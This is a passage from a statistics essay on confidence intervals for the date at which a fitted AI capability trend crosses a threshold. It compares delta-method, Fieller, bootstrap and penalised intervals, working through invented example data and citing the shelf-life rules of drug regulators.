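A pollution example is closer still to forecasting. Some economists think pollution rises with national income up to a turning point and then falls. Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, estimated that point for sulphur dioxide at $12,800 per person in 1985 dollars. The delta interval was $9,400 to $16,200, and Fieller's was $10,000 to $26,700. The highest income in the data was about $18,100. Someone who saw only the delta interval would think the turning point lay within the range of the data, but Fieller's interval allows it to lie well above the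 highest income observed.

### How often does the interval miss?

A narrow interval is a fault only if it contains the true value less often than it should. Simulations can check this because the researcher chooses the true value. Staiger and colleagues fitted a simple model of inflation and unemployment to 80 half-years of data and simulated artificial histories from it. They tried four combinations of true slope and natural rate, one at the estimates and three at the edge of what the data allowed. Across these combinations, the 95% delta interval contained the true value between 64% and 99% of the time, while the Fieller-type interval's coverage was generally close to its stated level. The delta method's test statistic was furthest from a normal distribution where the slope was weakest. Fieller's test was also better at ruling out values far from the truth, even after both tests were adjusted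 to reject the true value equally often.

Franz simulated ratios of two means with samples of 20 and 500 pairs, varying the noise in the numerator and denominator. Fieller's intervals always had coverage near 95%. The delta-method intervals were accurate where the denominator was typically significantly different from zero, and failed elsewhere. However, he reports coverage in broad bands, one of which runs from 90% to 99%, so intervals counted as accurate could miss the true ratio up to 10% of the time instead of 5%.

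Economists have run similar tests on instrumental-variables estimates, which use an outside source of variation to isolate a cause. With one such source, the estimate is a ratio of two regression slopes, and Hirschberg and Lye show that its usual standard error is the delta method's. They review simulations by Zivot, Startz and Nelson in which tests using that standard error rejected the true value far too often when the denominator was weak and the confounding strong. Intervals equivalent to Fieller's contained the true value close to 95% of the time in every case. Kiviet later found that the usual test could also reject too rarely when the confounding was moderate.

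None of these simulations extrapolates a trend to a distant threshold, but coverage in the six-model case is simple to calculate. If the true slope and scatter equal the fitted values and ȳ is treated as exact, the delta interval with the Student-t multiplier contains the true crossing date in between 94% and 95% of samples. By coverage alone, the delta method does well.

The misses are unbalanced, however. The true date falls after the late end in nearly 5% of samples and before the early end in under 1%, when a balanced interval would have 2.5% on each side. If a sample makes the trend too steep, the estimated date is too early and the standard error is too small, because the standard error shrinks even faster than the wait as b rises. A sample that makes the trend too shallow gives a wide interval that usually still includes the true date. Using 1.96 instead of 2.776 as the critical value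 lowers coverage to about 88%, and the date then falls after the late end in about 9% of samples.

### When the two intervals agree

The delta method is reasonable when the slope is many standard errors from zero. The crossing date is then almost a linear function of the slope over its plausible values, so the delta-method and Fieller intervals nearly coincide. Lye and Hirschberg estimated the fare at which a Titanic passenger had an even chance of survival. The denominator of their estimate was 5.5 standard errors from zero, and the intervals were £32.8 to £64.5 by the delta method and £33.7 to £67.9 by Fieller's. The delta method is also available in most statistical packages for almost any function of the estimates, whereas Fieller's theorem applies only to ratios.

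The usual rule of thumb is that the delta method is adequate when the denominator is more than three standard errors from zero. Hirschberg and Lye (2017), in *A graphic comparison of the Fieller and Delta intervals*, say that many comparisons found the Fieller and delta intervals agree above that level. Franz recommends the delta method for 95% limits only if the standard error is less than a third of the denominator, which means g below about 0.43 with a multiplier of 1.96.

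That is too generous for crossing dates. The table gives the ends of each interval as multiples of the estimated wait from the mean release date until the trend reaches a distant threshold.

| g | Slope in standard errors from zero (multiplier 1.96) | Delta interval | Fieller interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.6 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.91 to 1.11 |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 0.78 to 1.22 | 0.82 to 1.29 |
| 0.10 | 6.2 | 0.68 to 1.32 | 0.76 to 1.46 |
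| 0.43 | 3.0 | 0.34 to 1.66 | 0.60 to 2.90 |

At the limit of Franz's rule, the delta interval ends at 1.66 times the estimated wait and Fieller's ends at 2.90 times. If the true slope is exactly three standard errors from zero, the delta interval for a distant threshold covers the true crossing date about 91% of the time, and nearly every miss is a crossing later than the interval's end. The delta interval ends earlier than Fieller's by g/(1 − √g) times the estimated wait, so keeping the gap to about 6% of the wait requires g no higher than 0.05.

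Counting standard errors is also unsafe in small samples. Franz gives an example from a study of retinal cells with only three pairs of measurements. The ratio's denominator is 4.3 standard errors from zero, so it passes the three-standard-error rule. But with two degrees of freedom the Student-t multiplier is also 4.3, and g is 0.985. The estimated ratio is 1.88, with a delta interval from −1.88 to 5.64 and a Fieller interval from −0.02 to 498.75. Because g includes the multiplier, it reveals the problem that a plain count of standard errors misses. The function described on R Documentation's *fieller* page returns g and the delta variance along with Fieller's limits, so checking takes no extra work.

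Agreement between the two methods also depends on how far the crossing is from the mean release date. Hirschberg and Lye say that the methods agree best when the denominator is precise and the ratio has the same sign as the covariance between its two parts. For a crossing date, whether the signs match depends on which month the forecaster numbers zero. Renumbering the months doesn't change the gap between the intervals, so the distance is a better guide than the signs.

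### Can a correction for skewness repair it?

Statisticians have looked for a compromise between the delta interval, which can be misleadingly short, and Fieller's, which can be infinitely long. Wang (2015) found in simulations that existing methods often had the wrong coverage or sometimes gave infinitely long intervals. *Re-examining confidence intervals for ratios of parameters* (Ratsimalahelo, 2025) proposes two additions to the delta method that keep the interval finite.

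One correction is an Edgeworth expansion, which adds a term for skewness to the normal approximation. The cutoff z becomes z + κ(z² − 1)/(6√n), where κ is the estimated skewness. Since z² is the same for 1.96 and −1.96, both cutoffs move by the same amount, so the interval shifts without changing length. For the six models, Fieller's interval is 30.5 months long and the delta interval is 23.8, so shifting the delta interval cannot reproduce Fieller's.

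The other addition corrects the estimate for bias. Because of the curvature, a ratio tends to be too large on average, so the correction shrinks it. When the numerator and denominator are independent, the formula multiplies the ratio by 1 − 1/t², where t is the number of standard errors between the denominator and zero. For the six models, this cuts the wait from 24.5 months to 23.8 and moves the crossing from month 32 to month 31.3. The matching standard error rises to 4.40 months, and with the Student-t multiplier the interval runs from month 19.1 to month 43.5. Both ends are now further from Fieller's. The correction reduces the estimate's average error, but it moves the late end of the interval earlier when it should be later.

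Ratsimalahelo tested the methods on 10,000 simulated data sets for each setting. With normal data, every method had coverage between 94% and 96%, but the denominator in that design was 25 standard errors from zero even in the smallest samples, so g was about 0.006, too small to make the delta method inaccurate. With strongly skewed data and 25 observations, coverage in one setting was 81% for both the delta method and Fieller's, and 87% for the Edgeworth interval with bias correction. In another, coverage was 92.3% for Fieller's and 91.6% for the delta method.

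The gains for skewed data deserve some caution. With 1,000 skewed observations, coverage of the delta interval was still only 86% to 90% when it should have been close to 95%, so something other than small samples seems to be affecting those figures. The corrections may help when the measurements are skewed, but the skewness of a crossing date comes mainly from dividing by an uncertain slope, and none of these simulations had a weak denominator. Both corrected intervals are also always finite, and no method that always gives a finite interval can guarantee its coverage when the slope may be close to zero.

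## When does the interval have no end, and what does that mean?

A forecaster who fitted the invented trend six months earlier, before the last two models came out, would have had only four points, from months 0, 3, 6 and 9. The line through them is y = −0.96 + 0.25x. It has the same slope as the six-model line and reaches 128 hours at almost the same date, month 31.8. But Fieller's test on these four points rejects no date after month 15.2, so the 95% set has no upper end. The set also contains every date before month −51.3, more than four years before the first model.

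The points scatter about as much as before (s is 0.58 instead of 0.54), but they determine the slope much less precisely. The dates span 9 months instead of 15, so Sxx drops from 157.5 to 45 and the standard error of b doubles to 0.086. With only two degrees of freedom, q rises from 2.776 to 4.303. The 95% interval for the slope is therefore 0.25 ± 0.372, or −0.122 to 0.622 doublings a month, which includes zero. The slope's p-value is about 0.10, and g is 2.21.

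### Why the late end disappears

With six models, the low end of the slope's interval is 0.131. The lower edge of the confidence band always rises at least that steeply, and it reaches the threshold at month 54.4. With four models, the low end of the slope's interval is −0.122. The lower edge rises until about month 7.5, peaks at −0.76 (a horizon of about 35 minutes), then falls. It never comes near the threshold of 7, so once the upper edge reaches the threshold, the band contains it at every later date.

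The interval has no late end exactly when the slope's confidence interval includes zero, or equivalently when g is at least 1. In the t-test, T(x) now levels off at −2.89, which is smaller in size than the cutoff of 4.303, so the test never rejects a date for being too late.

### Three shapes

The set can take three shapes, and Greenwell and Schubert Kabban show how to recognise them on a chart. If a horizontal line at the threshold cuts both edges of the band, the set is an ordinary interval. If the line cuts the same edge twice, the set is two half-lines with a gap between them. If the line misses both edges, the set contains every date.

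The shape depends on two numbers. The first is the slope divided by its standard error, which is 2.89 for the four models. The second is the distance D from ȳ to the threshold, divided by the standard error of ȳ. For the four models, D is 6.835 doublings and the standard error of ȳ is 0.29, so the second number is 23.6.

| Shape of the set | Condition | Four models, 128-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
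| Interval | slope is more than q standard errors from zero (g < 1) | confidence levels below 89.8% |
| Two half-lines | slope is within q, but slope² + distance² is above q² | 89.8% to 99.8% |
| Every date | slope² + distance² is at most q² | above 99.8% |

The table gives slope and distance in standard errors. At exactly 89.8% confidence, where g equals 1, the set contains every date from month 18 onward.

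The conditions can be seen on a diagram with the slope on the horizontal axis, the remaining distance on the vertical axis, and a confidence ellipse around the estimate. In von Luxburg and Franz, the confidence set for the ratio of distance to slope is an interval when the ellipse doesn't touch the vertical axis, where the slope is zero. The set is two half-lines when the ellipse crosses that axis but doesn't contain the origin, and every value when it contains the origin. In the last case, the data are consistent with the slope and the distance both being zero, so they don't rule out any ratio.

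A forecaster with a distant threshold will almost never see that last shape, in which the set includes every date. At 95%, it occurs for the four models only when the threshold is within 0.92 doublings of their average, or a horizon between about 35 minutes and just over two hours. For example, the fitted trend passes one hour at month 3.8, but a flat line at one hour also fits the four points fairly well. That line is at the threshold on every date, so the 95% set excludes none.

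The shape depends on the confidence level as much as on the data:

| Confidence level | q | g | Crossing dates not rejected (four models, 128 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.08 | month 25.8 to 42.6 |
| 80% | 1.89 | 0.42 | month 20.9 to 83.1 |
| 95% | 4.30 | 2.21 | after month 15.2, or before month −51.3 |
| 99% | 9.92 | 11.8 | after month 9.9, or before month −6.0 |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | 119 | every date |

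Any noisy trend goes through the same sequence as the confidence level rises. The six-model slope has a p-value of about 0.004, so its set also has no end above roughly 99.6% confidence. Whether a trend has a last plausible crossing date therefore depends on the confidence level.

### The crossings in the past

The dates before month −51.3 come from falling trend lines, not from a bug. For example, the four models average 1.1 hours at month 4.5, and a line through that point that falls by 0.106 doublings a month would have been at 128 hours in month −60. The slope's confidence interval extends down to −0.122 doublings a month, so the data do not exclude such a line.

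The two half-lines are one continuous stretch, joined at infinity. The steepest upward slope in the interval, 0.622, reaches the threshold around month 15. As the slope falls towards zero, the crossing moves later without limit. Once the slope turns negative, the crossing lies in the distant past. It moves towards the data as the decline steepens, reaching about month −51 at the steepest decline in the interval.

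Most forecasters would not take a falling trend seriously, and they can explicitly assume that the trend is rising and has not yet reached the threshold. The crossing date then cannot be in the past, so they can drop the past branch of the confidence set. If the assumption is true, this never removes the true date, so the trimmed set has the same coverage as the full set.

The trimmed set still has no end, because a positive slope can be arbitrarily close to zero. A trend that rises by 0.007 doublings a month, for example, crosses the threshold around month 1,000. *Confidence Regions in Linear Functional Relationships* (Zhang, 1994) derives a region for a ratio known to be positive that improves on trimming Fieller's set at zero.

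### What the data still exclude

The p-values of individual dates show that the data still contain information when the confidence set has no end, and that such a set is not a forecast that the threshold will never be reached. The middle column of this table gives the slope that a line through the centre of the data needs to cross the threshold on each date.

| Candidate month | Slope needed (doublings a month) | p-value |
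|---|---|---|
| −60 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 31.8 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.11 |

The best estimate is still month 31.8. The four models are strong evidence against a crossing in month 10 and fair evidence against month 15, which has a p-value of 0.048. Month −60 stays in the set because its p-value is 0.054. As the date moves later than the best estimate, the evidence against it grows slowly and then levels off, because crossings in month 1,000 and month 10,000 both require a nearly flat line, and a flat line has a p-value of 0.10. A forecaster with only these four points can't distinguish a slow trend from no trend, and so can't rule out any date after the best estimate at 95% confidence, however late it is.

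For the same four models, the delta method gives an interval from month −9.1 to month 72.8. This interval is worse at both ends, although it looks more informative. Its first 24 months, up to month 15.2, are dates that the data reject, and the first nine of those months fall before any of the four models existed. It also leaves out every date after month 72.8, even though the data reject none of them.

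### Is a 95% set that contains everything absurd?

Critics of Fieller's method have long pointed to the case where the confidence set is the whole real line. A real number is certain to lie there, so attaching only 95% confidence to that statement seems ridiculous. In *Multiple Testing Versus Multiple Estimation*, Scheffe (1970) called a confidence set improper if it has a positive probability of making a trivially true statement, and he classed Fieller's set as improper. He offered a substitute derived by treating the ratio as the direction of a line through the origin.

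The objection is fair as a complaint about wording, but the 95% describes the procedure, not any one set it produces. Franz notes that coverage calculations count the unbounded sets as containing the true ratio. Suppose 1,000 forecasters each compute a 95% set, and 100 of the sets include every date. Those 100 must contain the true date, so the roughly 50 misses all fall among the other 900, whose coverage is about 94.4%. This is not a contradiction, but a person holding one of the 100 has learned nothing about the date, and "95% confident" describes their position poorly. Franz reports a proposal by Tsao and Hwang to state the confidence as 100% when the set is the whole line and as 95% otherwise.

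The wider dispute is about whether a long-run coverage rate is useful to someone with a single data set. The philosopher Seidenfeld argued that the Neyman–Pearson theory, the source of the repeated-sampling definition of confidence, is inadequate as a theory of inductive inference. *In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals* (Mayo, 1981) replied to him. Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute to see that a confidence set with no end correctly shows what the regression can exclude.

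*Likelihood-based inference for the ratios of regression coefficients in linear models* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2006) shows that several standard likelihood intervals, like the t-test interval, can cover the entire line. A likelihood interval contains the values that make the data not too improbable compared with the best-fitting value. As the ratio, here the date, goes to infinity, its profile likelihood (the highest likelihood available at each value) levels off above zero, at the likelihood of a flat line. For the four models, that level is 3.7% of the maximum, so an interval that includes every date with at least 3% of the maximum likelihood has no late end. For the six models, the level is 0.1%.

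Lowering the confidence level can give a finite interval. The 80% interval, from month 20.9 to month 83.1, is valid as long as the level was fixed beforehand. If a forecaster tries 95%, gets a set with no end, and then lowers the level until an end appears, the level depends on the data, so the interval's coverage no longer matches its stated level. It is better to decide in advance to publish two or three levels side by side.

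### The bound that survives

The set has an early end even when it has no late end, because the early end depends on the steepest plausible slope, not the shallowest. Often the early end is enough, such as when someone needs to know how soon the trend could reach 128 hours so that they can prepare in time.

To get only a lower bound on the crossing date, the forecaster can put the whole 5% error rate on one side. The test then rejects a date only if the fitted line is too far below the threshold on that date. In 95% of repeated samples, a bound calculated this way falls no later than the true crossing date. For the four models, q falls from 4.303 to 2.920 and the bound is month 17.9, compared with month 15.2 for the early end of the two-sided interval. For the six models, the bound is month 25.3, compared with month 23.9.

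The one-sided bound also needs the assumption that the trend rises. With four models, the slope is 2.893 standard errors above zero, just under the cutoff of 2.920, so the one-sided test also fails to reject dates more than 240 years before the first model. For the same reason, the date has no upper bound at 95% confidence, though at 90% it has an upper bound of month 83.1.

Drug regulators have used this kind of bound for decades to set shelf lives. A drug loses strength or accumulates breakdown products in storage, and the manufacturer has to state how long it stays within limits. The FDA's *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004), the American version of an international guideline, recommends fitting a line to the measurements over time and taking the earliest date at which the 95% confidence limit for the mean reaches the acceptance limit. If the direction of change is known, the limit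 is one-sided, with the lower limit used for a quantity that falls and the upper limit for one that rises.

In one of its examples, a breakdown product must stay at or below 1.4%, and the manufacturer has 12 months of data. The upper one-sided limit reaches 1.4% at 31 months, which supports the proposed shelf life of 24 months. The same calculation, with log2 hours in place of the breakdown product and 7 in place of 1.4%, gave month 17.9. Regulators don't need the late end of the set, because a drug that lasts longer than its label harms nobody.

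The guideline is much stricter than AI forecasters about extending a line. A fitted line can be checked within the range of its data but, as the FDA text points out, not beyond it. So for a product stored at room temperature, even with a statistical analysis, supporting data and no significant change under harsher storage conditions, the shelf life may be at most twice the period covered by the data and at most 12 months longer. The manufacturer must then confirm the extended shelf life with further measurements. Under that rule, the four models would support statements up to month 18 and the six models up to month 27. A regulator would accept neither estimate, since both put the crossing near month 32, although the two one-sided bounds would fall just within the limits. The caution applies to the bounds too, because a trend that bends upwards can reach 128 hours before month 17.9.

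A consolidated Q1 guideline now replaces Q1E and the rest of the series from Q1A to Q1F, according to the EMA's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products*. ICH's April 2025 draft kept the rule of using the earliest date at which the 95% limit meets the criterion, with a one-sided limit where there is only one criterion. The final version appeared on 26 November 2026 with several changes from the draft, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*.

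### Publishing only the finite intervals

Publishing a crossing date with its Fieller interval only when the interval is finite changes the coverage of the published intervals. The practice is tempting because an endless interval is less interesting to report. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban come close to recommending it when they say that the inversion interval should only be used when the regression slope is significant. Their advice is sensible as a warning against trusting flat lines, but it also changes the coverage of the intervals that get published.

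The problem is easiest to see when the threshold is distant, we treat ȳ as exact and the multiplier is 1.96. The confidence set then contains the true date when the fitted slope is within 1.96 standard errors of the true slope, and it is finite when the fitted slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The coverage among finite intervals is how often the first condition holds when the second does.

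| True slope, in standard errors | Samples that give a finite interval | Finite intervals that contain the true date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 97% |
| 2 | 52% | 95% |
| 1 | 17% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 13% |

The full procedure has 95% coverage in every row. In the bottom rows, the true trend is so shallow that the true crossing is extremely far off. A sample produces a finite interval only when chance makes the fitted slope much too steep or steeply negative, and that interval usually lies far too close to the data. The samples that would have covered the true date are the ones with endless sets, and those go unreported.

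As the true slope goes to zero, so does the last column. Jerzy Neyman conjectured this for Fieller's sets, and Tsao (1998), in *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models*, confirmed that under some conditions the minimum coverage, given that the interval is finite, is zero. Tsao concluded that using the intervals only when they are finite is not justifiable. Buonaccorsi and Iyer (1984) had already studied this conditional coverage in *A comparison of confidence regions and designs in estimation of a ratio*. Koschat and others proved the general result that no procedure with always-finite intervals can keep its stated level for a ratio, and the zero minimum also follows from this.

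How much this selection matters depends on the trend. The six-model slope is 5.8 standard errors from zero, and if the true slope is close to that, almost every sample gives a finite interval and the selection is harmless. It is a problem with short records and slow or noisy measures, where a forecaster might look at ten benchmarks, find two with significant slopes and publish crossing dates only for those. A milder form is to get an endless set from four models, leave it unreported, and publish once a fifth or sixth model makes the interval finite. This also reports only the samples that came out steep and with little scatter. Publishing the endless set when it occurs, or at least its early end, avoids the problem.

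### What the software prints

Programs handle an endless set in different ways, and some don't show the user that it is endless. When the set is two half-lines, the package by Greenwell and Schubert Kabban gives the error "The calibration line is not well determined" and prints the half-lines. In their example, at the 90% level, these run up to −282 and from 393 onwards. When the set is the whole line, the package returns the estimate with limits of minus and plus infinity and only a warning. Changing one option to "Wald", the package's name for the delta-method interval, always produces finite limits. The output then does not show whether the exact method would have given a finite interval.

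The statistics program JMP makes this substitution automatically. Its manual page, *Inverse Prediction with Confidence Limits* (2026), lists the possible shapes of the Fieller set, including a single half-line, and states that JMP presents Wald (delta-method) intervals when the set is the entire real line. For the four models and the one-hour threshold, Fieller's 95% set excludes no date, whereas the delta interval runs from month −1.2 to month 8.9. A reader shown only the delta interval would think the date had been estimated fairly precisely.

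A less visible difference between programs is the multiplier. According to JMP's documentation, some of its procedures use Student-t values for inverse prediction while another uses normal values, as the PROBIT procedure in SAS does, and the results differ. In a small sample, this choice can decide whether the interval has an end. If a program used 1.96 for the four-model trend, g would fall from 2.21 to 0.46, and the output would be a finite "95%" interval from month 20.7 to month 89.4. With two degrees of freedom, the true coverage of that interval is about 81%.

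## Can any method guarantee a finite interval?

No method can guarantee both a finite interval and its stated coverage when the true slope might be arbitrarily close to zero. *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models* (Gleser and Hwang, 1987) proves this for a class of problems that includes inverse regression, and therefore crossing dates. Several popular methods nevertheless always return two finite dates. They keep the late date finite either by relying on an assumption about the slope, which the forecaster may not have noticed, or by letting coverage fall below the stated level when the trend is slow.

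### Why an interval that always ends must sometimes fail

By the theorem, no interval for such a quantity can have both positive confidence and a finite expected length. Positive confidence means any guaranteed coverage above zero, so lowering the confidence level to 50% or 5% doesn't help. The expected length is the average over repeated samples, and it is infinite if there is any chance of an infinitely long set. Fieller's interval for the six models is 30.5 months long, but the procedure has an infinite expected length.

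The theorem holds because a very slow trend and a flat one produce almost the same data. Suppose the true line behind the four models is either flat or passes through the same centre but rises by 0.001 doublings a month. Over the nine months of data, the rising line gains 0.009 doublings, while individual models scatter around it by more than half a doubling. For any procedure applied to the four points, the probability of any given result differs by less than half a percentage point between the two lines.

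However, the flat line never reaches 128 hours, while the rising line reaches it in month 6,840, about 570 years later. A 95% procedure must include month 6,840 in at least 95% of samples from the rising line, so it must also include that month in at least 94.5% of samples from the flat one. A line that rises a tenth as fast gives the same result for a date 5,700 years away. So when the true line is flat, about 95% of the sets must extend to any given date, however late, which is impossible if every set has an end.

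Moss (2019), in *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model*, proves a general version of the theorem for use in meta-analysis and applies it to the ratio of two means. The proof takes the argument to its limit, where the set must be endless in at least 95% of samples from the flat line. The result carries over to steeper lines because, with normal errors, any four points that a flat line can produce could also have come from a rising one, though less often. The set must therefore have some chance of being endless whatever the true slope is. If the true slope were 0.25 with the four-model standard error, Fieller's set with a cutoff of 1.96 would be endless in about 18% of samples.

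Collecting more models doesn't remove the problem. Hwang and Liu (1992) point out that intervals that are always finite and have correct coverage in the limit of an infinite sample still have a minimum coverage of zero at any fixed sample size. With any fixed number of models, some nonzero slopes are too shallow to distinguish from zero, even though enough data would eventually distinguish each of them.

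### The true level of "plus or minus two standard errors"

Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to a wider class of models and applied it to the most common kind of interval, the estimate plus or minus a fixed multiple of its standard error. If the quantity being estimated is a ratio whose denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, this interval has a true confidence level of zero, whatever the multiple. That level is the lowest coverage over all possible slopes, so the interval may still do well when the slope is steep. Correcting the standard error can't fix this, and Edgeworth expansions and bootstraps fail for the same reason if they always return finite limits. Assuming a nonzero slope doesn't help either, because the slope can still be arbitrarily close to zero. *Confidence Sets under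 Weak Identification* (2026) restates the result for the usual estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The table shows how quickly coverage collapses for data like those from the four models. The calculation treats the standard error of the slope (0.086) as known and the distance to the threshold as exact. The percentile bootstrap draws many new slopes around the fitted one, converts each into a crossing date and keeps the middle 95% of the dates.

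| True slope (doublings a month) | Doubling time | True crossing | Coverage, delta method | Coverage, percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 4 months | month 31 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.086 | 1 year | month 84 | 81% | 97% |
| 0.017 | 5 years | month 400 | 47% | 87% |
| 0.0086 | 10 years | month 796 | 34% | 67% |
| 0.0043 | 19 years | month 1,587 | 25% | 0% |

Fieller's set has 95% coverage in every row. The bootstrap interval has much better coverage than the delta method's for moderately slow trends, but it can't contain a crossing in month 1,587. With this standard error and distance, its late end is never later than about month 1,270, whatever the estimated slope.

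A forecaster of AI might reasonably discount the last three rows, using knowledge about AI that the four data points don't supply. Nobody seriously expects time horizons to double once a decade, and the bootstrap has adequate coverage for trends that double every few months. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, trace such impossibility results to the breadth of the models the researcher allows, and point out that narrowing that range can make valid inference possible. They also note Donoho's finding that some problems with no valid finite interval still have valid one-sided intervals with only a lower bound. The crossing date is similar, since its interval can have a valid early bound when it has no valid finite late bound.

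### Several finite answers from the same four models

Treating the standard errors as known is one way to get a finite interval from the four models. This replaces Student's t cutoff with 1.96, so Fieller's set ends at month 89.4. The other intervals in this table make the same assumption.

| Method | 95% interval for the crossing |
|---|---|
| Fieller's set with cutoff 1.96 | month 20.7 to 89.4 |
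| Parametric percentile bootstrap | month 20.5 to 86.6 |
| Penalised Fieller method | month 20.0 to 72.3 |
| Normal prior on the slope, 0.20 ± 0.05 | month 27.2 to 58.3 |
| Delta method | month 13.2 to 50.5 |

The late ends range from month 50.5 to month 89.4, more than three years apart, although the data and the assumed scatter are the same. The delta method's late end comes from replacing the ratio with a straight line, but the others need separate explanations.

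The parametric bootstrap draws new values of ȳ and b from normal distributions centred on the fitted values. Its late end, month 86.6, corresponds to a slope of about 0.083, nearly two standard errors below the estimate. About two draws in a thousand have a negative slope. Their crossing dates lie in the distant past, so sorting by date puts them first, ahead of the steepest trends. If the forecaster instead counted them as trends that never cross and put them last, the middle 95% would run from month 20.7 to month 89.4, which is exactly Fieller's set with the cutoff of 1.96.

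Sorting matters far more when the slope is weak. If the fitted slope were only one standard error above zero, or 0.086, about 16% of the draws would have negative slopes, and the bootstrap interval would run from month −719 to month 808. Fieller's set with the 1.96 cutoff would exclude month −78 to month 31 and include everything else. The bootstrap interval would include all the dates that Fieller's method rejects and exclude the distant dates that it can't reject.

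The plain bootstrap of a ratio always returns a finite interval, because every refitted line has a nonzero slope and so gives a finite date, and percentiles of finite dates are finite. Nearly flat lines give very large dates, but the procedure can't return an unbounded interval even when that would be correct.

Another common version resamples the models, drawing four from the four with replacement and refitting the line each time. There are only 35 distinct samples, and four of these consist of a single model repeated, which determines no line. In the invented data each model scores higher than the one before it, so every line that can be fitted rises, and the resampling gives no sign that the trend might be flat. The 95% interval runs from month 14.7 to month 174.5. Its early end is the crossing date of the line through the first two models, and its late end is that of the line through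 the last two. Each of these pairs accounts for more than 5% of the usable resamples, enough to fix one end of the interval by itself.

### Bootstraps that can return an endless set

A bootstrap can avoid the problem by using the t-statistic, which is better behaved than the ratio. *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques* (Hwang, 1995) reports that earlier resampling intervals had low coverage and proposes this method instead. For a crossing date, the forecaster estimates from resamples how widely the t-statistic varies, uses that in place of Student's cutoff, and solves the same quadratic inequality as in Fieller's method. The solution can take the same three shapes. Hwang shows that the method is more accurate than Fieller's in large samples when the data aren't normal.

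Von Luxburg and Franz describe a method by Choquet, L'Ecuyer and Léger that also bootstraps the t-statistic but then multiplies the resulting cutoffs by the standard error of the ratio. This always gives a finite interval, so its coverage can be arbitrarily low.

Hwang's bootstrap method can capture lopsided errors by giving T different cutoffs on its two sides. The forecaster then has to solve two quadratic inequalities and keep the dates that satisfy both. Von Luxburg and Franz found that this sometimes gives a set that is bounded on only one side. For a crossing date, such a set could include every date in the distant past and none in the distant future, which would imply confidence about the slope's sign that the slope's own interval doesn't support. They recommend using the same cutoff on both sides, which implies that the errors in the numerator and denominator jointly follow an elliptical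 distribution, as normal errors do.

Their own alternative, the geometric bootstrap, drops that requirement. It makes separate bootstrap intervals for the numerator and the denominator, each at 97.5% confidence to give the final set 95%. On the diagram of slope and distance, the rectangle formed by the two intervals replaces Fieller's ellipse, and the set is again unbounded if the rectangle touches the axis where the slope is zero.

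The same construction works with normal intervals, without resampling. For the four models, with the standard errors treated as known, the rectangle covers slopes from 0.056 to 0.444 and distances from 6.19 to 7.48 doublings. Dividing the smallest distance by the largest slope, and the largest distance by the smallest slope, gives an interval from month 18.4 to month 137. This is longer than Fieller's interval because its endpoints combine extreme slopes with extreme distances, which rarely occur together. With Student-t cutoffs, the slope interval includes zero and the set is unbounded again.

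Von Luxburg and Franz compared the three methods on simulated pairs of variables with samples of 20, 100 and 1,000. They drew the data from normal distributions, from exponential distributions, which are strongly lopsided, and from Pareto distributions, whose extreme values can be so large that the variance is infinite. Each setting had 1,000 simulated data sets with 2,000 bootstrap resamples. The target coverage was 90%, which left more room to see coverage errors both above and below the target.

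With normal data, Fieller's and Hwang's methods were about equally accurate, with Fieller's coverage slightly too high and Hwang's slightly too low. The geometric method was clearly conservative. Skewness made little difference, even with 20 observations, because the averages were already close to normal. With infinite-variance Pareto data, coverage fell below 20% for Fieller's and Hwang's methods. The geometric method's coverage never fell below 70% when it used resampling intervals designed for heavy tails, but it lost most of this advantage when it used a standard bootstrap for the two separate intervals.

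They recommend Fieller's method unless the data have very heavy tails. This suits crossing dates, because a handful of models is too few to show whether the errors are heavy-tailed, and a bootstrap can only reuse the errors it has. The studentised and geometric bootstraps help guard against unusual error distributions, but neither guarantees a finite interval. Both keep their coverage only because they sometimes return an unbounded set.

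### A penalty that rules out flat lines

Geneticists who estimate the ratio of two regression coefficients have used a method that always gives a finite interval and stays close to Fieller's. *BEXCIS*, a paper on how evenly cells switch off one of the two X chromosomes, describes this penalised Fieller method and credits it to Wang and colleagues. In the notation for crossing dates, it chooses the slope β that maximises

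−(b − β)² / (2v) + λ log|β|,

where b is the fitted slope, v is its squared standard error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first part rewards slopes close to the fitted one. The second falls to minus infinity as β approaches zero, so the solution can never be a flat line. For a positive b, it is

b/2 + √(b²/4 + λv).

The method then adjusts the numerator to reduce the resulting bias and solves a quadratic like Fieller's. *Gene-Based Methods for Estimating the Degree of the Skewness of X Chromosome Inactivation* gives the formulas and sets λ to a quarter of the squared cutoff, which makes the interval always finite.

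This value works because the method then always treats the slope as significantly different from zero. If the fitted slope is k standard errors from zero and the cutoff is q, the penalised slope is √(k² + q²) of its own standard errors from zero, which is always larger than q. For the four models with Student's cutoff, k is 2.89 and q is 4.30, so the penalised slope is 5.18 standard errors from zero. The slope rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and the interval runs from month 12.9 to month 207, whereas Fieller's set has no end.

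The penalty is equivalent to a prior that weights each slope β in proportion to |β|^λ. Under this prior, a flat trend is impossible and a steeper trend is always more plausible than a shallower one. With Student's cutoff for four models, λ is 4.6, so a slope of 0.2 gets about 25 times the weight of a slope of 0.1. The method's users chose λ to make the interval finite, not because they believed this about slopes.

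Its effect is easiest to see when the fitted slope is close to zero. If four models had the same scatter but a fitted slope barely above zero, the method with a cutoff of 1.96 would raise the slope to 0.085, a doubling time of one year, and estimate a crossing around month 166. If the fitted slope were barely below zero, the method would change it to −0.085 and estimate a crossing in the distant past.

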